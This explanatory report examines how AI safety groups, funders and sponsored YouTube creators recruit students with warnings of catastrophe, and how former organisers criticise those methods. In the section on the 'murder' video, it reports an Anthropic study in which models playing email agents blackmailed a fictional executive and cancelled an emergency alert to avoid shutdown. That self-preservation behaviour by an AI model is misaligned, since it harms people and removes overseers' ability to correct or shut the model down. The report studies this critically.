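# Using warnings of catastrophe to recruit students into AI safety work

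## How are students brought into AI safety work?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The part that recruits on campuses mostly concerns catastrophe, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. University clubs, fellowships and online media bring students into this work, partly through catastrophe messaging, which is outreach that mainly warns that AI may cause mass death or extinction, often adding that little time is left. Organisers defend the warnings as an honest account of the stakes. Critics, some of them former organisers, say that the recruiting can rely on pressure, fear and opinions adopted from others. Much of the evidence about its effects on students is personal testimony.

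The argument that AI could cause extinction starts from the way engineers build it. They set an objective, let a system adjust itself over many trials, and keep whatever scores well, rather than specifying the behaviour they want. Systems often score well in ways nobody wanted. YouTube's recommendation algorithm was trained to hold people's attention and ended up recommending increasingly extreme videos. Some researchers think the same mismatch would be far harder to undo in a system more capable than its makers. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to gather these things and stop people from switching it off. Methods that control a weaker model may fail on a stronger one. Researchers who doubt the argument tend to doubt either that training produces systems with lasting goals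 of their own, or that AI will outgrow human control so quickly that nobody catches the early failures.

People who accept the argument usually conclude that too few researchers work on the problem. In 2022 one advocate of campus recruiting pointed out that leading companies were investing heavily in more general AI but little in making it safe, and that the vast majority of students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. Field-building, the organised effort to bring more people into the field, concentrates on universities because students have not yet settled on a career. It puts great effort into recruiting exceptional undergraduates because, by the same advocate's estimate, the most influential machine learning researchers collect about a thousand times as many highly influential citations as others. Timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed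 people at most work, also make recruiting more urgent, because a recruiter who expects this within a few years has less use for someone who will not be ready for ten.

### From club fair to job

This example follows a second-year computer science student whose American campus has an active university group, a student-run club that holds courses, talks and social events on AI safety or effective altruism. Few students complete her whole route, and some skip steps.

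Students first hear of an AI safety group at a club fair, in an email their department forwards, or through an online video, sometimes one sponsored by an AI safety funder. Some have already met the subject in a programme for teenagers. Whether this first contact mentions catastrophe depends on the group, and organisers' advice on this has reversed. In 2022, one advocate suggested leaving "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) out of publicity to look more mainstream. At a later workshop, around 15 organisers voted 9 to 0.5, counting half-votes, in favour of naming catastrophic risk in advertising. The same organisers voted 8 to 3.5 against being "as truthful as possible in your outreach, including being ~doomy". That question combined truthfulness with gloom, so a vote against may reflect only a dislike of opening with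 doom. Still, most of them were willing to name the danger in advertising without saying how likely they thought it was.

Some groups take a gentler approach. Organisers of a new group at the University of Buenos Aires presented it as an exploration of AI's risks and its effects on society, and introduced the heavier topics through the readings. They report that a physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research discovered there that the field was much bigger than that.

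Our student then applies for an introductory course, a reading and discussion programme of several weeks that groups often call an intro fellowship. The application takes her at least a quarter of an hour. Organisers want it to take a little effort because that puts off people who would drop out, and most of those who voted thought a group should accept fewer than half of its applicants. Many courses descend from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher who worked at OpenAI, first compiled in January 2021. In its early form, four to six students did two and a half hours of reading and exercises at home each week, then met for an hour and a half of discussion led by a facilitator. Organisers later found that many participants did not do the reading, and most of those who voted now prefer to hand it out in the session, where dinner helps with attendance.

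That curriculum covers existential risk early, straight after an introduction to machine learning, so a student who signed up from a bland email learns about extinction at that point, if not before. The technical topics follow from the discussion of risk. Students read, for instance, about reward modelling, in which engineers train a second system to predict what people would approve of, and about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The curriculum ends with careers in AI safety.

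An organiser may next invite the student to a one-to-one talk about her plans. These talks leave no record, so outsiders know what was said mainly from participants' recollections. Both people have read the same material, so they probably take the risk mostly as given and discuss what she might do about it. Groups also commonly require students to finish the course before becoming full members. The organisers who voted all agreed that groups should be selective about members, hold members-only events and remove people who stop turning up.

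Those events include retreats, where newcomers spend a few days living alongside committed members. Some former participants have complained about them. The Global Challenges Project runs a well-established series of retreats. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on the advice of the funder Open Philanthropy, lists $441,000 for the project's student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology. The workshops' announced subject is catastrophe. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that supports university groups and has taken over the series, considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already met AI safety to "finally make the pivot into full-time work". It expected to hold six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. Larger conferences also put students in touch with people who work in the field.

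Unlike the "fellowship" a student might do in her first term, a research fellowship is a selective, usually paid placement for research or training. SPAR, which Kairos also runs, matches aspiring researchers with experts for part-time, remote projects. Kairos counted 309 participants in 55 countries in autumn 2025. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500, or roughly one applicant in ten. Fellows spend their days on a research project, and catastrophe becomes a background motive, though concern about it may still affect who is selected. A university organiser familiar with the programmes, replying to the Kairos announcement, wrote that its staff "strongly screen" applicants for people who care about making AI go well.

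The last step is a job, typically at a research organisation, a policy institute or an AI company. Kairos found about 80 people who had gone through its programmes and then taken full-time roles at organisations it considers core to AI safety. An AI agent looked up what past participants were doing, and staff checked each case by hand. Kairos had trained more than 600 people by late 2025, and 80 is a respectable minority given that most of them will not have finished studying or looking for work. Kairos believes its work accounts for a large share of these careers but grants that it is hard to be sure.

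The path into AI safety work has also become quicker. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years before they contributed anything, and now estimates five to nine months. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that looks for students to found new groups, says it is "not uncommon" for top talent to move from vague interest to a full-time post in six to twelve months. Both organisations are recruiters describing their best people (for SPAR, perhaps the top tenth), so the ordinary participant surely takes longer. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a much stronger sense of urgency, and its examples include people who drop out of university to work on AI safety and others who leave well-paid jobs to retrain. Of recruiters' own figures, Kairos's estimate comes closest to showing that students' decisions are influenced by the claim that time is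 short.

### Where the groups came from

Most of this recruiting grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. EA clubs had spread to more than 80 universities by 2022, and their introductory course gave AI safety organisers a model to copy. The 2022 advocate knew of only 16 groups that ran substantial AI safety activities, and most of those were EA clubs for which AI safety was a secondary activity. One argument for separate groups was that "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers to an average computer science student. AI safety reading groups had also drawn dozens of participants in a term, many of whom a general EA club would not have reached. The advocate also warned that clumsy recruiting could leave students with a poor impression of the field or interest them in building powerful AI faster.

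The split then spread to the organisations that support the groups. In December 2023, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) proposed building a service for AI safety groups inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had mostly supported EA clubs, and spinning it off as an independent body within about six months. The service would have its own public identity, in part to reach organisers from outside EA. Kairos started in mid-2024. On campus, the separation is incomplete. Organisers at the workshop voted 9 to 3.5 against the view that a group could comfortably hold joint socials with the local EA club, but they disagreed about whether to actively keep their distance from EA in general.

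The number of groups rose from 16 to about 30 by November 2022 and later to about 70. In late 2025 Kairos said its network had nearly 100 groups worldwide. Growth has been uneven, and the AI Safety Seeding Initiative finds groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. It is now looking for founders at universities including New York University, whose EA club was one of the 16 groups in 2022. Student clubs lose their leaders every summer, and organisers say that finding successors is one of their main difficulties.

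Supporters of university groups think they are worthwhile because they seem to produce people who stay in the field. The Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. This is good evidence that groups matter to people who ended up in the field, but the survey, by design, did not include students who came to a few meetings and left.

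### Who pays for them

One funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), backs most of the groups. It used to pay student organisers directly, but in July 2025 it closed that programme and handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced a replacement that combined funding with the mentoring Kairos already offered. Pathfinder covers a group's expenses, such as computing time and pizza, and pairs each organiser with an experienced mentor. Graduate students can also apply for a stipend for the time they spend on the group. Kairos reports that it has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

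Funding has since grown about tenfold. Kairos gave university groups a little over $1.4 million in grants in about its first year. In 2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years for all its programmes. This is a small part of the donor's budget, since Coefficient Giving (2026) planned to allocate around $1 billion that year across AI safety and the prevention of catastrophic biological risks, but it greatly expands campus recruiting. Kairos has grown from three staff in January to twelve and aims to have eighteen by the end of the year. It plans to fund regional organisers who each support many groups, start new groups at leading universities, and open residences where organisers can learn from one another. It is also building Talent Commons, a database through which field-building organisations share information about promising participants, who can see their entries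 and opt out. Kairos credits staff at Coefficient Giving with "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans", so the same few people influence both the funding and how it is used.

### What students have already heard

By the autumn of 2026, organisers could no longer assume, as they could in 2022, that a newcomer knew nothing about the danger. In September, CNN's *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described how Molly Kinder, a mother, came upon AI insiders' warnings of human extinction on social media while walking home from her children's school. Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, covered a former Anthropic researcher's warning in *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Around two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of the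 month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, though that wording sets a low bar. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, the risk that AI safety groups focus on most.

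Those figures are for adults of all ages. Polls of young people show a lot of unease about AI, mostly about work and study. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 42 percent of respondents to Gallup's survey of Generation Z were anxious about AI and 31 percent were angry. The share who felt angry had risen nine points in a year, while the share who felt excited had fallen fourteen points to 22 percent. A Gallup researcher's working theory was that students near graduation fear for their jobs. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 45 percent of college students expected AI to take opportunities away from them and 16 percent expected it to create more.

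The most recent survey of students went out while the extinction warnings were spreading. Dartmouth (2026) questioned 1,003 US college students, weighted to represent the country, between 10 and 23 September 2026. Its key findings concern coursework and careers. Seventy percent thought AI had made take-home work unfair, 84 percent that writing with AI can hurt students' writing skills, and 55 percent that strong AI skills would be important for their careers. A separate sample of Dartmouth's own students was calmer about employment than Harvard's respondents. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports that 84 percent of them thought AI was changing jobs in their intended field rather than eliminating them. Dartmouth is a highly selective college, and the two polls asked different questions, so the gap may be weak evidence of students' mood in general.

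People who have heard a warning also may not act on it. In June, before the September warnings, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent placed AI among their two most important issues. If students are anything like these voters, a group that opens with the danger tells many of them something they already half believe. The group can add the reasoning behind the claim, company, and something to do. Many of the newest applicants to Kairos's programmes trace their interest to public events, such as the appearance of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kairos reports that strong applications have increased, though more slowly than weak ones.

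## How do online videos and sponsored creators reach students?

Without any contact with a university group, a student can hear from online videos that AI might kill everyone. AI safety organisations make some of these videos and pay established creators to make others. Most are made for the general public, and students see them as part of that audience.

For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. In April 2026 the Washington Post reported on a newer drive to persuade everybody else, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Political opponents blame the campaigns for making the public more negative about AI, but the organisers say they are filling a gap in public knowledge.

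### Who pays, and for what

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), has reached far more people by paying other channels than through its own. All the videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, the science channel of the author Hank Green, drew 1.8 million. Each drew roughly 200 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's channel, from people who were used to trusting the presenter.

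A sponsor can strongly influence a video's content. For Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video*, a writer at the animation channel worked on the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and ControlAI's staff gave several rounds of comments. The script was adapted from The Compendium, a written case for taking extinction risk seriously. Viewers therefore get something close to ControlAI's own argument in Rational Animations' style.

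Creators can also apply for funding from the *Digital Media Accelerator*, run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of uncontrolled AI development. The institute started the programme in 2025 and had paid for 30 projects by April 2026. According to its application form, it planned to spend $100,000 a month. It prefers creators who already have a following and will cover AI safety regularly. Since September 2026 it has given priority to videos about the industry's race to replace people, harmful incidents, and how humans could lose control of AI. Creators must disclose the funding in a way that suits their platform.

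The Frame Fellowship trains the creators themselves. According to its founder's report on the first round, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026), eleven fellows were chosen from more than 150 applicants and spent eight weeks in San Francisco between January and March. The program's listing, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend. Sixty percent of what fellows published during the program had to concern AI's effects on society. Videos about either workplace automation or catastrophe counted, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction.

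Speakers at the closing event in Berkeley encouraged bluntness. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told the fellows to drop the field's jargon. He described starting conversations in bars and Ubers with "I think we might all die."

The founder counts more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views from the first round. Sixty percent of the fellows later received funding or contracts from organisations including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. Those creators now have a financial reason to stay on the subject, even if their views on it change. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* (2026) introduced a second round, which brought 14 people to San Francisco for ten weeks from September and placed several of them with AI safety organisations.

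A more demanding scheme, a Berkeley residency called Plz Don't Kill Us, has offered up to 100 creators free housing and food in exchange for daily short videos about existential risk. This comes from a blog post by the firm Winsome Marketing, *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*, whose writer doubts that anyone can post daily and stay accurate.

Price is a large part of the appeal. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an early pitch for a programme like Frame, promised about 120 minutes of viewing for each dollar and called this "attention arbitrage". A more careful attempt, *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), multiplies the minutes people watched by three ratings and divides by the cost:

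- The first rating is for the audience. Viewers count for more if they are influential, very intelligent or at a pivotal time in their careers, which is a fair description of the students that recruiters want.
- The second is for how well the message comes across, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber.
- The third, from −1 to 1, is for how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. A funder who most wants viewers to change careers might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development.

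None of the three adjustments is for accuracy. By this measure, a good channel delivers 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, against about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement. The scores are rough. A TikTok creator who objected to his score of 18 recalculated it with his own figures for cost and viewing and got 389.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. At the Berkeley event, he said one of his videos had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", and that it then reached 10 million views. His published source list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, preserves an earlier title. The successful title was "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown". The titles differ by more than one word, and YouTube videos sometimes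 become popular late for no clear reason, so "murder" may not fully explain the increase in views.

Both titles refer to a study that Anthropic published in June 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the design. Researchers told each of 16 leading models that it was working as an email agent for a company, and gave it an archive of emails. Both the company and the emails were fictional. A model could learn from the archive that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, produced a blackmail threat in 96 percent of runs. In a more extreme version, Kyle was stuck in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. On average, the models cancelled it about 60 percent of the time.

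The numbers in the video are right. Its narrator also reports a less alarming result: explicitly instructing Opus not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. He also discloses that this was an experiment. The line about murder comes 16 seconds in, and at 39 seconds he explains that Anthropic had set up a "sting operation".

The word "literally" is wrong, though, because nobody was in a server room and Kyle did not exist. The earlier title was also wrong, since the target was an invented executive, not a researcher.

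The narrator also goes too far in defending the experiment. In the transcript that Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) reproduces, he tells viewers that the researchers didn't bias the models in any way. But the situations were heavily loaded. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes Anthropic's researchers saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and calling the server-room test "extremely contrived". In some versions, emails showed that Kyle's colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind, which made persuasion look hopeless. The narrator does have a point about the instructions, which were fairly neutral. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and Salib notes that the wording was gentler than in an earlier experiment, where researchers told a model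 that nothing except its goal mattered.

He also doesn't mention that Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert. He lists "Claude Sonnet", without a version, among the models that cancelled it most often.

Salib, a law professor, also writes of "murder" and of models that "opted to kill Kyle", but his readers learn from the line under his headline that these were simulations. People who see a YouTube title in their recommendations often scroll past and take away only the claim that an AI tried to kill someone. A title can also reach an audience before the video does. In a clip transcribed in Cockatoo's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, a streamer reads out a video's title, remarks that this happened "pretty fast" and only then plays the video.

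Creators commonly change a video's title after launch. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how staff at another AI safety channel make dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch. They test versions against each other for about six hours at a time and keep the winners, and they swap titles as well. These tests measure what people choose to watch and can't detect a misleading title, so accuracy depends on what the creator is willing to test. The same team found that attention-grabbing words such as "dark reign" did not necessarily do better.

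Spartz has since moved further towards fiction. He told the fellows that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", and his recent videos describe ways AI might take over. Social Discovery's channel statistics page, *Species*, lists a May 2026 video called "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario".

### AI in Context

The channel with that thumbnail routine, AI in Context, belongs to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that has published the fullest figures on any of these videos. In 2025 the nonprofit narrowed its work to AI, aiming to explain the risks and connect its users with jobs in the field. The channel's first long video retells AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which rapid AI progress could end in human extinction. The makers had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. According to *Retrospective and learnings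 from AI in Context* (2025), the video had 8.9 million by December 2025, and it has since passed 10 million. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched, and the average view lasted a little over nine minutes. A second video, about the days when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million views by December 2025.

80,000 Hours deliberately opened its video with a story. In its launch announcement, it explained that viewers could get drawn into a story before they knew or trusted the channel, whereas a video arguing that AI poses an existential risk might need that trust first. A reader replied that specific predictions require more trust than an argument does, because people can inspect an argument's assumptions. The reader seems right that viewers should demand more reason to trust predictions, but 80,000 Hours was probably right that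 viewers are more willing to watch a story. Another critic complained that the video didn't make clear how far the scenario rests on its authors' personal judgement. But someone who had avoided AI 2027 for the sake of their mental health found the video approachable, and a viewer who had already read the scenario commented under Chana and Aric's copy of the announcement that the video was more moving.

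The channel changed its approach for its third video, on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, when the team wanted to go through a whole argument for existential risk at least once. 80,000 Hours says it doesn't agree with everything in the book and that the video covers where its own staff differ. The video also includes interviews with a congressman, a former Trump adviser on AI and a podcaster, who hold a range of views.

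Making these videos does not necessarily frighten the people who work on them. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), the writer, who helped make a video about the book, recalls finding its scenario "increasingly silly" during production. The writer became frightened only after the incident involving Hugging Face.

### Creators who leave extinction out

Plenty of the money goes to less alarming videos, such as those that explain how researchers measure AI progress or show existing systems behaving oddly. These may also be a better way to reach people, because the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety.

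Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly discusses AI in terms of work and jobs. About 70 percent of her audience are women, many of them in Africa or the African diaspora, and she thinks they might otherwise hear nothing from people in AI safety. The second round of fellows included a video journalist who covers fraud and fake media, and a researcher with a doctorate in AI who tries to separate evidence from opinion in her or his explainers.

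Hank Green takes sponsorship from ControlAI but does not share its conclusion. In a statement to the Post, he said he wants to show viewers a variety of opinions, and that he takes all of them seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is a real attempt at balance, but someone who watches only the sponsored SciShow episode won't come across those interviews. Green has also praised AI in Context's MechaHitler video and told his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would recommend it more. 80,000 Hours could see no clear effect on the video's view count.

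### Where the viewer goes next

The channels may give much the same warning, but they lead viewers to very different next steps. The "murder" video ends by sending people to another Species video, about an AI takeover. ControlAI wants political action and offers tools for writing to lawmakers. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, reports that the British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which won over perhaps five to ten parliamentarians. Both writers disclose that they belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped found.

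80,000 Hours links its videos most directly to careers. When its first video came out, an academic commenting on the launch announcement followed the links from the video to careers and then to jobs. Three of the top five jobs were at companies building AGI, and an article on whether to work for such companies was much harder to find. The academic worried that inexperienced people would take these jobs and be expected to help the companies build AGI faster. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours' policy is not to list jobs at the leading companies that advance AI's capabilities. Another commenter said the video left some dread and a feeling of "there's nothing I can do", which was probably worse for young people. 80,000 Hours later accepted that it could have made the next steps clearer. In March 2026 it built a page that directs people according to whether they need more background, more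 skills or a list of opportunities. One reader still wanted suggestions for people who don't plan to work in AI safety, such as where to donate.

BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* lists it as hiring a creator to make short videos, and it is also among the organisations that later funded or hired Frame fellows.

### Who watches, and who joins

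Nobody appears to have published the ages of these viewers. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour, and calls the videos' impact the team's biggest open question. It values an hour of viewing at between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than website readers to be the kind of person it is looking for and probably pay less attention, but fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours any other way.

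The organisers seem to want to reach young people. Frame's founder wanted a writer who could speak to Generation Z, and a fellow in the second round planned a show to make AI's hardest questions entertaining for the same generation. The creators that advocates approach are often science educators. None of this shows how many students are watching.

Figures on what viewers do afterwards are even scarcer. The academic who followed the links guessed that tens of thousands of people would go from video to job board, but based this on the assumption that 1 percent of viewers consider changing careers. Viewers' actions are easier to count when a creator asks for one specific thing. The animator behind the channel Siliconversations made a video that repeatedly urged viewers to email their representatives. Another creator estimated that it produced about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or 2.5 percent.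 Sending an email takes minutes, so the share of viewers who later take a course or change careers must be far smaller.

The evidence that online videos lead people into AI safety careers is personal testimony. While compiling *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, its author asked roughly 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. All of them mentioned Robert Miles first, and three said they work in AI safety because of his videos. The respondents were already interested in the field, so their answers can't show what share of his viewers went on to work in it.

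Frame's founder was also recruited this way, though by a written scenario, AI 2027. The founder came across it a few months after graduating from the University of California, Los Angeles, turned down a six-figure consulting offer and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety. In autumn 2026 a Frame fellow began making videos for MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, to widen its pool of applicants. If MATS asks applicants how they heard of it, their answers could give the first real count of viewers who became recruits.

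## What do former members say went wrong in campus groups and retreats?

Members of campus groups have written about their experiences at length, mostly on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Two of the fullest critiques appeared there in May 2022 and August 2023. Both are personal testimony about EA clubs, which ran most of the AI safety activity on campuses at the time. In the comments, organisers and the people who supported them said which complaints they accepted.

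### Scripts, notes and persuasion

In *Bad omens in current community building*, Hawking (2022) describes being put off by a campus EA group. Hawking had known about EA for years before university. The group offered newcomers a walk with a committee member who would talk about EA and give career advice, which felt to Hawking like the approach of a student religious society. Acquaintances then said confidently that EA wanted to trick students into signing away their future income. Hawking stayed away, and came round to the ideas later through older members who never tried to convert anybody.

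The most concrete complaint is that some organisers introduced EA by reading out a script, and some logged their conversations with students, without asking them, in the kind of software that sales teams use to track customers. Hawking objected that both practices seemed designed to win converts, and that organisers were surprised when anyone minded. A script can also simply help a nervous beginner, and notes can help an organiser remember who wanted to hear about what. One friend said he would "run far" from almost any group that recited somebody else's speech to recruit him, however harmless its beliefs. Hawking advised organisers to drop any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it.

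The broader complaint is that organisers persuaded people when they should have explained things to them. Another friend took an introductory course whose first session laid out the basic arguments and invited criticism. When he offered some, the organisers thanked him, gave no answer that satisfied him, and built on the claims he had disputed without returning to them. One unnamed organiser admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make those moves. The remark was passed on by a critic, and it describes a temptation more than anything the organiser did.

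The complaint about records is the easiest to fix. One commenter thought the notes were acceptable if organisers told people about them, asked what they wanted to hear about, and deleted entries on request. Kairos's Talent Commons database only partly meets these conditions because it lists people until they opt out.

### Alice, Bob and the highly engaged member

Groups at the time measured success largely by how many "highly engaged EAs" they produced, meaning people who had made the movement central to their lives and careers. Hawking argued that this target drove away the people the movement most needed, and used the example of two invented students at the first session of an introductory course to explain how.

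Alice has talked to communists, members of the alt-right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts. She is used to hearing arguments she can't answer on the spot, and she doesn't take that as proof that they're right, since she is an undergraduate and their arguments come from professors. She can see that EA's work would be important if its claims were true, so she suspends judgement. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the facilitators thank her for raising the point and carry on as before, which leaves her unimpressed.

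Hawking describes Bob, who came to university without much direction and would secretly like somebody to tell him what to do. Accepting the arguments would give him important work, a way to be a good person and a close group of friends who share his goals, so he would like them to be right. He has never considered these questions before, and "if they're wrong, he's not even sure how he'd tell".

Suppose a funder hires an organiser in the hope of gaining ten more highly engaged members, and the organiser sincerely believes the world needs them. Alice wants to discuss the philosophical foundations of the duty to rescue strangers, while Bob wants to know how to help. An organiser with one free hour will probably spend it on Bob, and in that one case the choice may be right. The problem grows when Bob becomes an organiser and recruits in the way that worked on him. If each organiser produces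 two successors a year, the number of organisers at least doubles annually, so most members will soon have been recruited by whichever method works fastest. In a movement that doubles every year, half the members have been there for less than a year, and they are the ones teaching the newcomers.

Organisers would struggle to notice these problems. They can count the students who stay, but others just stop coming and, if asked why, may give whatever answer ends the conversation. Students who hear from them that the group is a cult never turn up at all. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

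Hawking also compares some presentations of existential risk to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward that you can't quite rule out. Several readers objected to the comparison because people who worry about AI usually think catastrophe is fairly likely. One commenter took Hawking to mean, more loosely, a habit of bringing up enormous moral stakes to make people change their lives. Students who have seen this elsewhere will be wary of the next person who does it, whether or not the danger is real. If so, catastrophe messaging would probably drive Alice away sooner than a milder opening.

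Hawking concedes that aiming for full commitment makes sense in AI safety, because one person who does the work is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who find the subject important but carry on as before. The case against that aim is strongest for skills such as policy, management and judgement about priorities, which EA leaders said they lacked more than technical expertise in AI. Hawking tries to extend it to AI safety by claiming, without evidence, that the field's very best researchers all reason unusually well. If so, groups that lose people like Alice may be losing the best recruits and keeping the worst.

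### What readers said about Alice and Bob

The organisers who replied mostly recognised this description. One who had worked on EA groups in Cambridge since 2015 said they heard the word "cult" all the time. At that year's fair for new students, volunteers at an affiliated table further along overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult after leaving the EA table. About 2,000 to 3,000 people passed through, so these were only 1 or 2%, though the volunteers can't have heard everybody. Friends of friends told the organiser that EA seemed like a cult because the free books, all by long-standing members, felt like doctrine and membership seemed to be all or nothing.

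Another commenter gave little weight to what a few 18-year-olds say after a glance at a stall, and called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation". One could as easily invent Cindy, a sharp sceptic who is attracted to EA, and Dennis, an aimless believer who wanders off to another table. This criticism is fair. Hawking describes a possible mechanism and some friends whom groups put off, but doesn't count how many people like Alice left or how many like Bob stayed.

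James Aung, then at the Global Challenges Project, doubted this explanation because he thought most student groups were too small and chaotic to pursue any target hard. He thought their leaders neglected people like Alice because they were short of time, and talking to people who disagreed took more patience than talking to those who already agreed. "A patient EA carefully explains ideas, a hurried EA aims to persuade", he wrote. He had himself been fervent and argued badly as a beginner. Hawking wanted funders to be suspicious of organisers who produced many highly engaged members, while Aung wanted to give organisers more resources so that they had time to talk to Alice.

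Another person doubted that EA had been selecting for credulity, because its members were good at forming, testing and correcting beliefs by the standards of the world at large. Someone replied that EA could attract careful thinkers and still mistreat them once they arrived. Organisers who judge people's reasoning by whether they reach the organisers' own conclusions end up rewarding deference, which is adopting a belief because trusted people hold it, without assessing the reasons.

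A commenter who had seen more than a hundred candidates for jobs and grants discussed said that how people thought almost always mattered more than whether they agreed. Someone else, who had seen about five organisers appointed, thought the standard was lower for them and that friendliness and familiarity with EA counted for more. The first commenter accepted that this was possible, since a campus may have only one plausible candidate.

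The training requirement partly supports this. The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) programme for new groups required at least one founding organiser to have spent 25 hours on EA ideas, about as long as an introductory course takes. A CEA staff member called this a minimum, said the programme screened applicants further, and added that some great organisers had come straight out of an introductory course.

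### A president's account of Columbia

The later critique, *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, came from a student called Dave, who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's EA club and left the movement. In his first year he heard that the club was a cult, which intrigued him, and he took its introductory course that spring. Three months later he flew to San Francisco for a large EA conference and then a retreat. There he found himself nodding at ideas he knew nothing about and occasionally saying "that makes sense". He knew not to change his beliefs much after any single conversation, but almost everybody told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it. His doubts returned over the following months, after he had become president, partly because he reread critics, including Hawking.

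His post goes through the course week by week, in a caricature that he admits is exaggerated:

- Weeks one to three tell students that they can do immense good, that some charities are far better than others, and that they should care about animals.
- In week four the world might end, and students should take this more seriously than anything so far.
- Week five introduces longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a major moral priority. Students who find it odd hear that they should take ideas more seriously.
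- In week six, AI is going to kill everyone and students should work on it.
- Week seven asks for their own opinions, and the facilitator lectures anyone who criticises EA.
- Week eight tells them to go to a conference, a retreat or the San Francisco Bay Area.

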